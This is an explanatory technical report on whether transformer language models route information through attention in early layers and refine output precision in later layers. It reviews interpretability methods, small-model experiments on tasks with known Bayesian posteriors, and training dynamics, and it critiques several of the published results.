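# Division of labour across depth in transformers: early routing of information and late refinement of precision

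## What routing, precision and depth mean in a transformer

According to one account of transformer language models, attention in the early and middle layers determines which words of a text pass information to which, and the later layers mainly refine the size, exactness or confidence of the output. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) states this account most explicitly. It calls the split the "frame–precision dissociation", in which attention sets where information flows and later transformations refine how exactly the network encodes its estimates.

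The transformer is the neural-network design behind nearly all current language models. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes a vector of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. The layers share one design, but each has its own weights. The model uses the last layer's output to compute a probability for every possible next token. Depth means a layer's position in the stack. Training, in which an optimiser adjusts the weights over many thousands of steps, also has early and late stages, and writers on this subject easily confuse these with early and late layers. In this report, "early" and "late" refer to depth unless the text specifies training.

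### Inside one layer

Each position in the text has a running vector, the residual stream. It starts as an embedding, a learned vector that stands for the token, and every sublayer adds its output to it. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write a standard layer as two additions:

h′ = h + Attention(Norm(h))

h_next = h′ + FeedForward(Norm(h′))

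Norm rescales the vector at each position to a standard size. The final vector equals the embedding plus the outputs of all the sublayers. At the start of training, every sublayer's output has the same expected size, but the stream grows as these outputs accumulate, so late layers change its direction less than early ones do. Small late updates are therefore partly a default result of the design. Training can offset this by enlarging the late weights, but Csordás and colleagues point out that the usual penalty on large weights discourages it.

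Attention is the only sublayer that moves information between positions. It consists of several heads working in parallel. Each head multiplies the vector at every position by three learned matrices, which gives a query q, a key k and a value v. The head then compares the query at position i with the key at each position j and turns the resulting scores into weights:

aᵢⱼ = softmaxⱼ(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d)

Here d is the number of entries in a query. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so the weights are positive and sum to 1. In a model that predicts the next token, j runs only over position i and the positions before it. The head's output at position i is the weighted sum

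oᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ

and an output matrix maps that sum back into the residual stream.

Routing means the attention weights aᵢⱼ, which determine where each position takes information from. The value pathway means the value and output matrices, which determine what a head passes along for given weights. McCormick (2025), following earlier work on transformer circuits, treats the two as nearly separate processes inside a head. *Gradient Dynamics of Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) makes the same division, associating attention with the frame and values with precision. *The Routing and Filtering Structure of Attention* (Jamil and Kapadia, 2026) uses "routing" more narrowly, for the part of the query–key scores that changes sign when two positions are swapped, and calls the rest "filtering". Attention weights depend on both parts, so findings about routing in this narrower sense do not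 carry over directly to attention weights as a whole.

The feed-forward layer applies two matrices with a nonlinear function between them, separately at every position. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) describe feed-forward layers as processing information within a position, and attention as moving and processing it between positions.

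After the last layer, the model normalises the stream once more and multiplies it by an output matrix, the unembedding, to get one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The final normalisation removes the stream's overall length, so a late layer cannot raise confidence by scaling up the whole stream. It has to increase the share of the stream that points towards the favoured token.

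Routing in one layer can depend on routing in another. Take the text A B C A B, where the likely continuation is C. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, describes how a two-layer model predicts it. A head in the first layer copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of C also holds information about B. A head in the second layer matches the current B against that information, attends to the position of C and raises the probability that C comes next. The second head could not find that position without the first. Routing that "settles early" can therefore hardly mean routing in the first layer alone. After a few layers, position j also holds information from several tokens, so an attention weight on position j is not quite a weight on token j.

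### A two-token example

In a simplified example that ignores normalisation and the rest of the model, an attention head draws on two tokens, and each token's value is a single number, the amount it adds to the difference between the logits of "yes" and "no". Attention scores of 2.2 and 0 give the two tokens weights of 0.9 and 0.1.

| Scores | Weights | Values | Head output | Probability of "yes" |
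|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 and 0 | 0.9 and 0.1 | 1 and −1 | 0.8 | 69% |
| 2.2 and 0 | 0.9 and 0.1 | 3 and −3 | 2.4 | 92% |
| 0.55 and 0 | 0.63 and 0.37 | 3 and −3 | 0.8 | 69% |

Tripling the values raises the output from 0.8 to 2.4. Confidence rises sharply while the routing stays the same, which is the pattern the frame–precision account describes. Shrinking the query to a quarter of its length, with the values still tripled, moves the weights closer together and brings the output back to 0.8, though the same token still gets the larger weight. Someone who saw only the output could not tell which of the two pathways had changed.

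So the weights set magnitudes too. The formula doesn't assign "where" to attention and "how much" to the values, so if a trained model divides the work that way, the division comes from training. The weights can change the output less than the values can, because they sum to 1, which makes the output an average of the values that can never exceed the largest of them. With values of 1 and −1, the output is at most 1, which limits the probability of "yes" to 73%.

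Attention weights can also mislead about which token matters. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) gives an example in which a weight of 0.1 on a value vector of length 20 contributes 2.0, twice as much as a weight of 1.0 on a value vector of length 1. For this reason, Kobayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring the length of the weighted, transformed value vector instead of the weight alone. An attention map can therefore stay constant while the token that dominates the output changes, so a stable map does not prove that information flow is stable.

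### Precision, entropy and calibration

Precision is how close an output quantity (a probability, an entropy or a number) is to its correct value. A layer that raises the probability of "yes" from 69% to 92% makes the model more confident, but it makes the model more precise only if the correct probability is closer to 92% than to 69%.

Entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, measures how spread out a distribution is, in bits. Four equally likely options have an entropy of 2 bits, and an outcome that is certain has 0. The same formula applies to attention weights, where researchers call it attention entropy. In the table, the weights 0.9 and 0.1 have an entropy of about 0.47 bits, and the weights 0.63 and 0.37 about 0.95.

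Calibration is agreement between the probabilities a model assigns and a standard, which can be either the true posterior or the observed frequency. The true posterior is the probability that Bayes' rule assigns given the evidence, and researchers can compute it only in artificial tasks. Under the observed-frequency standard, about 70% of the answers to which a model assigns 70% probability should be right. A model can meet this standard and still be far from the true posterior. For example, if the answer to half of a set of questions is "yes" and the text of each question always reveals the answer, a model that assigns 50% to "yes" every time matches the observed frequency perfectly, but the true posterior for each question is 0% or 100%.

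Agarwal and colleagues use the posterior standard. Their entropy calibration error is the absolute difference between the entropy of the model's prediction and the entropy of the exact Bayesian answer, averaged over positions. Different predictions can have the same entropy, as 70/30 and 30/70 do, so the researchers also compared the full distributions.

### Three claims that go by one name

The statement that transformers route first and refine later can mean any of the following:

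(a) routing settles early in depth;

(b) routing settles early in training;

(c) late layers adjust confidence or magnitude more than content.

Claim (a) needs interpretation before anyone can test it, because every head in every layer has its own matrices and no single attention map persists across layers. A workable version is that late layers need no new information from other positions. If researchers block late attention to earlier tokens and the predictions stay accurate, that supports the claim. If the predictions fail, or if the answer depends on late heads attending to sources that no earlier head had used, that counts against it. A late head that narrows its attention to fewer of the same tokens is a borderline case, because its attention weights change but it uses no new sources.

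Csordás and colleagues skipped layers in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, but only at earlier positions. Predictions at later positions barely changed, which shows that they depend little on what late layers compute at earlier positions. The test doesn't settle whether late layers at the current position still read information that earlier layers computed at those earlier positions.

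The natural way to test claim (b) is to compare checkpoints, copies of the model saved during training. The claim gains support if a layer's attention map stops changing at some step while the model's error continues to fall. It would count against the claim if the map kept changing for as long as the error fell, or if freezing the queries and keys at an early checkpoint halted further progress. None of this evidence concerns depth. A head in the second-to-last layer could find its sources in the first tenth of training and keep them, which would satisfy (b) but contradict (a). Agarwal and colleagues place the refinement in the late layers, but much of their evidence for stable attention compares checkpoints of one model.

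Claim (c) predicts that from some middle layer onwards, the leading candidate for the next token stays the same and only its probability changes. Finding that late layers regularly change the leading candidate would refute it. However, the distinction between content and magnitude is not sharp, because changing only a magnitude can change which token leads. Suppose that without the head in the example, "no" leads "yes" by 1 logit. The head adds 0.8 to "yes", so "no" still leads. If the head's values were tripled, it would add 2.4 and "yes" would lead.

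Either (a) or (c) can also hold without the other. Late attention might raise confidence by fetching more supporting evidence from earlier tokens, in which case (c) holds and (a) fails. Late feed-forward layers might also replace one answer with another without any attention, in which case (a) holds and (c) fails.

### Tools for looking inside

The logit lens applies the model's final output step, normalisation and unembedding, to the residual stream at an intermediate layer. It gives the prediction the model would make if computation stopped there, and it can show at what depth the eventual answer becomes readable in the output format. It cannot show that the model uses that prediction. *PatchLens* (2026), which explains such methods to non-experts, notes that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10. The lens can also miss an answer that is present, since middle layers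 may hold it in another format. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) reports decoding accuracy of about 0.05 to 0.08 in the middle layers with the plain lens, against 0.30 to 0.36 with a learned correction for each layer. With the correction, one computation also became visible six layers earlier. This is a serious problem for claims (a) and (c), because an uncorrected lens can make work appear to happen later than it does.

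Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, introduced this kind of correction and found that the plain lens systematically favours some tokens over others until the very end of the network. The tuned lens has its own bias because it learns to match the final output. Barez and colleagues warn that it may therefore skip over intermediate steps and make an early layer look more finished than it is. The two lenses can also disagree. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) finds that common words dominate the top predictions of early layers under the tuned lens, while rarer words dominate under the logit lens.

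Ablation removes or neutralises a component and measures the change in the output. Researchers usually replace the component's activations, the numbers it produces, with zeros or with their average over many texts. If performance collapses, the model needed that component, at least in this setting. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists the ways this can mislead. Zero has no special meaning inside a network, so the replacement may give later layers inputs unlike any they received in training. The damage then reflects this disturbance as well as the lost function. Ablation can also understate a head's importance when backup heads take over from it; in one study they compensated for about 70% of the lost effect. Ablating a whole head removes both its routing and its values, so separating the two requires a finer intervention, such as holding the attention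 weights constant while changing the values.

Patching replaces an activation with one from another prompt. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, an activation stored from a run on "The Louvre is in" is inserted while the model processes "The Colosseum is in". If the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation carries information about the landmark. Patching leaves unchanged everything the two prompts share, such as the language and the type of question, so it is more selective than ablation but reveals only what differs between the prompts. Copying activations from a working prompt into a corrupted one tests whether they are enough to restore the answer, while copying in the other direction tests whether the model needs them. When an output requires two components together, corrupting either one breaks the result, but restoring only one does not repair it.

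Patching can also mislead about the depth at which a model computes an answer, because an activation from a late layer already contains the results of the layers below it. If inserting that activation restores the answer, the answer was present at that layer, but the model may have computed it much earlier.

The depth at which an effect appears can also depend on the unit of measurement. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to a logit may raise a token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. In their patching example, which uses GPT-2 medium and a prompt about the city of the Eiffel Tower, the correct answer's rank jumps near layer 15 and its probability near layer 17, though the logit difference grows only modestly at those layers. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, also found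 that the choice of metric and corruption method could change the interpretation of patching results, in models of up to 6 billion parameters.

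## Small models trained on tasks with known correct probabilities

Agarwal and colleagues trained small transformers on artificial puzzles whose correct probabilities follow exactly from Bayes' rule, so that they could measure precision as well as confidence. They call these puzzles "Bayesian wind tunnels". A plainer name is "known-posterior tasks".

Every training sequence contains a new puzzle, so the model cannot succeed by remembering old ones. Training uses the standard cross-entropy loss, which penalises the model by −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the right answer. If the same evidence leads to answer A in 70% of puzzles and answer B in 30%, the average penalty is lowest when the model assigns them probabilities of 70% and 30%. Training therefore pushes any network towards the true posterior. The experiments test whether a small transformer reaches it and which of its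 parts perform the computation.

### The code task

The simpler task uses a bijection, a code that pairs each of 20 input symbols with a different one of 20 output symbols. The model reads input–output pairs one at a time and has to predict the output for each new input. No two inputs share an output, so every output that has already appeared is impossible, and all the others are equally likely. At step k the model has seen k − 1 outputs, and the correct entropy is

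H(k) = log₂(20 − k + 1)

| Step | Outputs still possible | Correct probability of each | Correct entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 5.0% | 4.32 |
| 2 | 19 | 5.3% | 4.25 |
| 3 | 18 | 5.6% | 4.17 |
| 11 | 10 | 10% | 3.32 |
| 19 | 2 | 50% | 1.00 |

Agarwal and colleagues describe the entropy as falling by one bit with each pair, but the first pair removes only 0.07 bits.

The transformer for this task has six layers with six heads each, a residual stream 192 numbers wide and 2.67 million parameters. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ different codes, far too many to memorise. After 150,000 training steps, the model's entropy differed from the correct value by an average of 0.003 bits across 2,000 codes not used in training. Individual sequences also followed the correct curve, so the match does not come from errors that cancel in the average. However, when the options are evenly balanced,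 small errors in the probabilities barely change the entropy. With two outputs left, a split of 53 to 47 instead of 50 to 50 changes it by only about 0.003 bits.

One attention layer could solve this puzzle in principle. A head could spread its attention evenly over the earlier outputs and subtract a large amount from the logit of each symbol that appears there. The impossible symbols would then have almost no probability, and the rest would remain equally likely. Since the puzzle does not require a division of labour across the six layers, any that exists comes from how this model was trained.

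### The hidden-state task

The harder task uses a hidden Markov model with five states and five symbols. The system moves at random between hidden states and emits a visible symbol at each step. Every sequence starts with a header that encodes new transition probabilities T (how often each state leads to each other state) and emission probabilities E (how often each state produces each symbol). The transformer estimates the current state after each of the 20 symbols that follow the header.

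The forward algorithm gives the correct answer by updating a belief α one symbol at a time:

αₜ(s) ∝ E(oₜ | s) × Σₛ′ T(s | s′) αₜ₋₁(s′)

The sum carries the previous belief through the possible transitions. The factor E then weights each state by its probability of producing the symbol oₜ just observed. In a two-state example, the belief starts at 80% in A and 20% in B, and each state has a 90% chance of lasting another step. The transitions shift the belief to 74% and 26%. If the next symbol is three times as likely under B, the odds of A to B become 74 to 78, so the belief becomes 49% in A and 51% in B.

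The transformer for this task has nine layers with eight heads each. Its average entropy error was 7.5 × 10⁻⁵ bits on sequences of 20 symbols, the training length, and rose to 0.0125 bits at 30 symbols and 0.0288 bits at 50. Five training runs from different starting weights gave nearly the same curves, and renaming the hidden states made almost no difference.

The smooth growth of the error past the 20th symbol is weak evidence for Agarwal and colleagues' inference that the model learned a general recursive algorithm. Nine layers are too few for 50 successive updates if each symbol takes one layer. Old symbols also become less relevant as the hidden state changes, so a formula that uses only recent symbols can come close to the right answer. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (Dai, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found such a formula in a transformer with one layer and one head. The transformer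 attended to a few recent symbols, and its output weights nearly matched those of the best linear predictor that uses the last eight. Its task was easier, because all the sequences came from one fixed hidden Markov model whose probabilities the network could store in its weights.

Some of the figures for these models are inconsistent. Nine layers of the stated width would contain about 7.1 million parameters, but Agarwal and colleagues give 2.68 million. In a comparison of several architectures, they also report transformer errors of 0.007 bits on the code task and 0.049 bits on the hidden-state task. The second error is about 650 times the headline figure for that task.

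The comparisons with other networks also weaken the case that these tasks need attention. An LSTM, an older recurrent design, solved the code task without attention, and Mamba, a newer one, tracked hidden states with an error of 0.024 bits, about half the transformer's 0.049. Other networks of similar size without attention failed, with errors of 1.85 bits on codes and about 0.40 bits on hidden states. But the network that failed on codes is a poor baseline, because assigning equal probability to all 20 symbols at every step would give an error of only 1.1 bits.

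### Three proposed stages

Agarwal and colleagues then examined the trained models, mainly the one for codes, and proposed a mechanism with three stages. In layer 0, the first of the code model's six layers, attention binds each symbol to its own direction in the model's vectors, which creates a "hypothesis frame" for the later layers. In the middle layers, attention gradually narrows to the candidates that the evidence still allows. In the late layers, routing stays fixed while the network encodes its remaining uncertainty more precisely.

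Part of the evidence for the binding stage comes from ablation. Removing one head in layer 0 reduced the model's accuracy far more than removing any other head, and many later heads were partly redundant. This shows that the model depends on the layer 0 head, but not what that head does. Damage in layer 0 also passes through five more layers before it reaches the output, so ranking heads this way tends to make early ones look more important.

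The remaining evidence for binding comes from the keys in layer 0. If the keys of different symbols are orthogonal (at right angles), a query can select one symbol without also selecting others. The usual measure is the cosine between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are orthogonal. After training, the average absolute cosine between keys was 0.052, which Agarwal and colleagues compare with 0.082 for random vectors.

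That baseline looks too high. In d dimensions, the cosine between two random vectors roughly follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1/√d, so its average absolute value is about

√(2 / (πd))

For d = 192, the chance value is 0.058, which would make the trained keys about 10% closer to orthogonal than chance. With the published baseline of 0.082, the difference would be 37%. If 0.058 is the right comparison, the keys are nearly orthogonal almost entirely because the vectors are wide, and training contributed little. If the researchers measured keys inside a single head, where d is 32, the chance value would be 0.141 and training would have had a clear effect. The published baseline matches neither of these chance values.

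For the elimination stage, Agarwal and colleagues compared queries with keys in the first and last layers. Each query was moderately similar to many keys in layer 0 but to only a few in layer 5, which the researchers interpret as the remaining candidates. This interpretation is incomplete because the remaining candidates are outputs that have not yet appeared, and attention can only select positions that exist in the text. A candidate symbol may have appeared earlier as an input, but it is unclear what the model would gain by attending to it there.

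They also found that removing any one of the six layers raised the error more than tenfold, which they take as a sign that each layer adds a step the others cannot supply. Tenfold is a low threshold, since ten times 0.003 bits is still only 0.03 bits. Some of the increase may also come from the disturbance that any ablation causes.

The evidence for the refinement stage comes from comparing the code model after 100,000 and 150,000 training steps. The researchers collected the outputs of attention and plotted them along the few directions in which they varied most. At 100,000 steps, the outputs for low-entropy cases, in which few candidates remain, sat in a tight cluster. By 150,000 steps, they had spread out along a smooth curve, ordered by the correct entropy. Accuracy improved over the same period, mostly near the end of each sequence, where the model has to tell apart cases with two, three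 or four candidates. The attention maps barely changed. This combination of stable maps and improving accuracy is the frame–precision dissociation.

If a head's attention weights stay the same and its output changes, the values must have changed. The value matrices may be different, or earlier layers may now supply different inputs to the same matrices. Agarwal and colleagues do not specify whether each plotted point is the output of one head or of a whole attention sublayer, so the plot does not narrow down where the improvement began.

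### Training time is not depth

The dissociation compares checkpoints, so it bears on claim (b), that routing settles early in training, and not on claim (a), that it settles early in depth. Its support for claim (b) is limited because both checkpoints come from the last third of the run. They show that the maps had settled by step 100,000 while accuracy was still improving, but not whether the maps settled early in training.

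*A Controlled Study of Attention-Only Transformers* (2026) provides stronger support for claim (b), from transformers of several sizes and designs. It tracks the stable rank of each weight matrix during training, a measure of how evenly the matrix's effect spreads over different directions. The stable rank of the query and key matrices reached its final level within the first quarter of training, while that of the matrices that write content into the residual stream kept rising for much longer. In standard models, this longer rise occurred in the matrix at the end of the feed-forward layer. It occurred in the attention output matrix only in models without feed-forward layers. However, stable rank is an indirect measure of routing, since a matrix can change which tokens it favours without changing its stable rank.

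Routing can also start to develop after other parts of the model. *Focus and Dilution* (2026) trained a simplified transformer on Markov data, sequences in which each symbol depends only on recent ones. The model's outer weight matrices took on a simple structure first, while the query and key matrices kept the form of their random starting values. The query and key matrices changed next, while the outer matrices stayed nearly still. Attention shifted between about steps 350 and 550, so this result may describe only early training. A model could begin in this order and still finish learning its routing long before its content. Agarwal and colleagues predict, from the way gradients act on attention scores and values, that routing settles first, but a general rule of that kind would have to allow for this case.

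The three-stage account's own measurements across depth count against claim (a). In the code model, queries in layer 5, the last layer, are far more selective than those in layer 0. This does not refute the claim, because narrowing attention to fewer of the same tokens is a borderline case. But the account also provides no evidence across depth that late routing stays fixed. If routing had settled by the middle of the stack, the last layer's attention should resemble that of the layers just below it, and comparing layers 0 and 5 cannot show that it does.

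### Which sublayers do the arithmetic

Agarwal and colleagues also tested which sublayers bring the model closer to the right numbers. For each sublayer, they fitted a linear probe (a weighted sum of the residual stream's entries) to predict the correct entropy from the stream just before the sublayer, then applied the same probe to the stream just after it. The probe's error fell most across the feed-forward layers. The researchers conclude that these layers perform most of the numerical update, while attention mainly fetches the information for it.

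This complicates the idea that attention weights set the frame and values set the precision. The plot of attention outputs suggests that precision improves in the heads' outputs, but the probes suggest that the refinement happens in the feed-forward layers, which are not part of the value pathway. Both findings can be true, since a feed-forward layer can improve the inputs from which the next layer computes its values. But in that case the refinement need not happen in the value matrices.

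The researchers also report the probe result inconsistently. In the caption, they define the plotted quantity as the error after the sublayer minus the error before it, so a negative number is an improvement, but they then describe positive numbers as improvements. If they misread the sign, the feed-forward layers made the probe less accurate. The method also has a weakness whichever sign is right. If a sublayer moved the entropy information to a new direction in the stream, the error of a probe fitted on the old direction would rise even if no information was lost.

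### Training without late attention

In the most direct test of depth, Agarwal and colleagues used the hidden-state task to train a variant of the nine-layer model whose top two layers had feed-forward sublayers but no attention. The variant could adapt to the missing attention throughout training, which avoids the main weakness of ablating a finished model that has no chance to adapt.

| Symbols in the sequence | Error of the full model (bits) | Error without late attention (bits) | Ratio |
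|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (training length) | 0.000075 | 0.00157 | 21 |
| 30 | 0.0125 | 0.555 | 44 |
| 50 | 0.0288 | 1.79 | 62 |

At the training length, the result is fairly consistent with claim (a). The error is 21 times higher without late attention, but it is still only 0.00157 bits, half the code model's error. Seven layers of attention gather nearly all the information the model needs, and feed-forward layers can do the remaining computation. But the full model's extra precision comes from attention in the late layers, where it is least likely under the frame–precision account.

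The variant fails on longer sequences. At 50 symbols, its error is 1.79 bits, more than four times that of the network with no attention. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that late attention is essential for stable updates over long sequences, which counts against claim (a) as a general rule.

Two features of the design limit that conclusion. The variant has fewer attention layers in total, so a version without attention in two early layers would be needed to show that the location of the missing attention matters. The model also learns a separate vector for each position in the sequence, and training on sequences of 20 symbols leaves the vectors for later positions untrained. The full model may simply handle these untrained vectors better than the variant does.

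The size of the collapse is also puzzling. If the variant remains accurate on the first 20 symbols, an average error of 1.79 bits over all 50 requires an average error of about 3 bits on the other 30. But the entropy of a distribution over five states cannot exceed 2.32 bits, so either the variant gives probability to outputs that are not states, or longer sequences make its early predictions less accurate too.

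### Similar divisions in other small models

Several other groups have looked inside small transformers that learned tasks with known answers. They also find that attention gathers evidence and later steps turn it into the right probabilities. In most of these models, though, this work is divided between the parts of a single layer.

Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, trained a one-layer transformer on a hidden Markov model with three states. After attention, the residual stream held only a partial belief. After the feed-forward layer, it matched the correct one. They could predict the partial belief from theory. Attention starts from the long-run probability of each state and adds a separate correction for each past symbol:

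belief ≈ P(state) + Σₛ [P(state | symbol s) − P(state)]

Such a sum cannot be exact, because Bayes' rule multiplies evidence. Suppose there are three equally likely states, the state does not change, and each of two observed symbols would alone raise the probability of state A from 33% to 70% and leave the other two states equally likely. Adding both corrections to 33% gives an impossible 107%, while Bayes' rule gives 92%. The feed-forward layer has to correct this error.

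The attention weights in this model also encode a quantity, so the line between frame and precision is not sharp. The weights hardly depend on which symbol occupies a position, and they shrink with each step of distance by a constant factor, which matches the rate at which the hidden state's dependence on its past decays. In one of the models the factor is 0.55, so a symbol one step further back counts 55% as much, and one two steps further back counts 30% as much.

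*Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) describes a similar order in transformers trained to predict simulated walks on a grid. Just after attention, the residual stream contained almost nothing but the walker's coordinates divided by the number of steps. The normalisation steps and the feed-forward layer then turned this into the output each kind of walk required. Sixty recurrent networks trained on the same data mixed the coordinates with other information. The separation therefore seems to come from attention, which is well suited to computing averages, rather than from the task.

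The closest match to late refinement of magnitude comes from a model with 4,051 parameters. Mohammadpour and Franke (2026), in *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes*, trained 45 two-layer transformers on groups of three symbols, one for a cause and two for its effects. Suppose each effect matches its cause 90% of the time and the cause's two values are equally likely. One effect then makes the matching value of the cause 90% likely, two effects that agree make it 98.8% likely, and two that disagree leave each value at 50%.

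In the trained models, attention produced a coarse belief with three settings, one for each value of the cause and one for undecided. The final normalisation then turned this into an approximate posterior, whose strength depended on how many symbols the model had processed. Normalisation rescales the whole vector, so changes elsewhere in the vector make the belief larger or smaller. When the researchers altered the internal belief, the predictions changed broadly as Bayes' rule requires. These results support claim (c), that late computation adjusts magnitude more than content, although the adjustment comes from normalisation, which is part of neither the value pathway nor the feed-forward layers.

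None of these models is deep enough to test whether routing stops partway through the layers. A large transformer could repeat the same two steps in every layer, with attention bringing in new evidence and the feed-forward layer then correcting the sum.

### The 2026 follow-up

No independent group appears to have rerun the original code and hidden-state experiments. Two of the original researchers and a new colleague extended them in *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (Dalal, Misra and Parekh, 2026). They gave transformers puzzles in which the model must also work out what kind of code it faces. In one kind, every pair works in both directions, so if 3 maps to 9, 9 maps to 3. A model with 2.8 million parameters came within 0.011 bits of the correct entropy when it had to distinguish such codes from arbitrary ones. This result adds to the evidence that small transformers can match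 exact posteriors. The study does not test the three stages, because the researchers leave ablations of heads and layers to future work. They plan to release their code so that others can replicate the results.

One of their failed models shows that an early attention map can be misleading. In its task, the output was the input plus a fixed shift, but the symbols changed meaning in every sequence, and a header gave their current order. The model, which had 25 million parameters, never learned to use the header, yet one head in layer 0 placed 78% of its attention there, compared with 36% under uniform attention. When Dalal and colleagues scrambled or removed the header, the error stayed at 1.55 bits.

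## Why training might fix attention before values

The idea that attention settles before values rests on a calculation about a single attention head. In *Gradient Dynamics of Attention*, Agarwal and colleagues derive how training changes a head's attention scores and values. They argue that the pressure on the scores to change fades first, which would explain why attention maps stay the same between two late checkpoints while accuracy improves. The argument concerns claim (b), that routing settles early in training.

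### The two gradients

Training adjusts the network by gradient descent. For each number in the network, the gradient is the rate at which the loss rises as that number rises, and each training step moves the number a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate sets the size of the step.

Let uᵢ be the gradient of the loss L with respect to the head's output at position i, oᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ. This gradient acts as an error signal, since moving the output against it lowers the loss. With cross-entropy loss, it equals the predicted probabilities minus the correct answer (1 for the right token and 0 for the rest), carried back through the output matrix.

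Each value vⱼ enters the output at position i multiplied by aᵢⱼ, so its gradient is

∂L/∂vⱼ = Σᵢ aᵢⱼ uᵢ

A value therefore moves to correct the errors of the positions that attend to it, in proportion to how much they attend.

The score gradient takes two steps. Raising the weight aᵢⱼ adds more of vⱼ to the output, which changes the loss at the rate

bᵢⱼ = uᵢ·vⱼ

A negative b means that the value helps. But the weights sum to 1, so raising the score sᵢⱼ also takes weight away from every other token. The derivative of softmax is

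∂aᵢₖ/∂sᵢⱼ = aᵢₖ(δⱼₖ − aᵢⱼ)

where δⱼₖ is 1 if j = k and 0 otherwise. Multiplying by bᵢₖ and adding up over k gives

∂L/∂sᵢⱼ = aᵢⱼ (bᵢⱼ − E[b]), with E[b] = Σₖ aᵢₖ bᵢₖ

Training raises the attention scores of tokens whose values help more than the head's current average and lowers the others. The gradients on scores and values reinforce each other. A token that helps gets more attention, so its value moves further towards correcting the error at the position attending to it, which makes the token more helpful.

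### Why the score gradient fades

Suppose the error signal is u = (1, 0) and the head attends to two tokens with values v₁ = (−1, 0) and v₂ = (1, 0). Then b₁ = −1 and b₂ = 1, so token 1 helps and token 2 harms. If the attention weights are 0.7 and 0.3, E[b] is −0.4, and the gradient for token 1's score is 0.7 × (−1 + 0.4) = −0.42.

| Weights on tokens 1 and 2 | Score gradients | Lengths of the value gradients |
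|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.3 | −0.42 and +0.42 | 0.70 and 0.30 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | −0.02 and +0.02 | 0.99 and 0.01 |
| 0.01 and 0.99 | −0.02 and +0.02 | 0.01 and 0.99 |

When attention is almost entirely on token 1, the score gradient is about a twentieth of its earlier size, but the gradient of token 1's value is close to its maximum. With two tokens, the score gradient of token 1 simplifies to a₁a₂(b₁ − b₂). The product a₁a₂ approaches zero as either weight approaches 1, which is called saturation.

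In the last row of the table, nearly all the attention is on the harmful token, and the score gradient is just as small. Attention can therefore freeze even when its pattern is not the best one. Training also pushes v₂ towards (−1, 0), and once v₂ equals v₁, the score gradient is zero and no longer favours the token that originally helped. Real heads have less freedom to adjust each token's value separately, because one value matrix produces the values of all tokens, and it cannot extract information that a token does not carry.

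Agarwal and colleagues give a different reason for the freeze. Once all the attended values are equally useful, every bᵢⱼ equals E[b] and the score gradient vanishes, while the values keep changing as long as some error remains. But their formulas imply that the values do not stay equally useful. If two tokens have identical values and weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the next step moves v₁ more than twice as far as v₂. Token 1 then becomes more useful, and its score starts to rise again. In this two-token example, attention stays fixed while the values change only if the weights are equal or attention has saturated.

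They also argue that value updates continue unless the loss is exactly zero. In a task with real uncertainty, the loss never reaches zero, but once the predictions match the true posterior, the updates average to zero and the values stop improving too.

A small simulation in the same work shows that attention can become sharp without being well chosen. It used one attention head and five positions, with random inputs and random labels. Within about 100 steps, attention concentrated on a few positions and the loss fell, even though with random labels there was no correct source to find.

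### The comparison with expectation–maximisation

Agarwal and colleagues compare this process with expectation–maximisation, a standard method for fitting models with hidden variables, such as clusters. The expectation step computes the probability, called a responsibility, that each cluster produced each data point. The maximisation step moves each cluster's centre to the average of the points, weighted by responsibility. In the comparison, attention weights correspond to responsibilities and values to centres.

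The researchers call the comparison with expectation–maximisation an analogy and an "interpretive framework". Expectation–maximisation has an objective that each step is guaranteed to improve, but they do not derive one for attention, and their values respond to error signals rather than to data points. The analogy also does not explain why attention would settle first. In expectation–maximisation, the responsibilities are computed from the centres, so they keep changing until the centres stop. Attention weights can stay fixed while the values change because they come from separate query and key matrices.

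### A simulation that had barely begun to learn

To test the account, Agarwal and colleagues trained one head to predict a sequence of eight symbols. Each symbol had a 30% chance of repeating, and otherwise the sequence usually moved to a nearby symbol. The input at each position was a noisy vector for the previous symbol. They compared plain gradient descent, which used a learning rate of 0.01 throughout, to a schedule that raised the rate to 0.1 for the values only. They ran each method for 1,000 steps from five random starts.

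| | Faster values | Plain gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| Final loss | 1.970 | 2.058 |
| Final entropy of predictions | 1.998 | 2.077 |
| Accuracy | 24.4% | 20.0% |
| Steps to reach a loss of 2.058 | 430 | 1,000 |

The faster schedule reached plain gradient descent's final loss 2.3 times sooner. The researchers say both methods approach the theoretical minimum entropy, which they give as 1.829 bits. But a uniform guess over eight symbols has an entropy of 3 bits, or ln 8 = 2.079 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). If the figures are in nats, plain gradient descent finished with almost uniform predictions.

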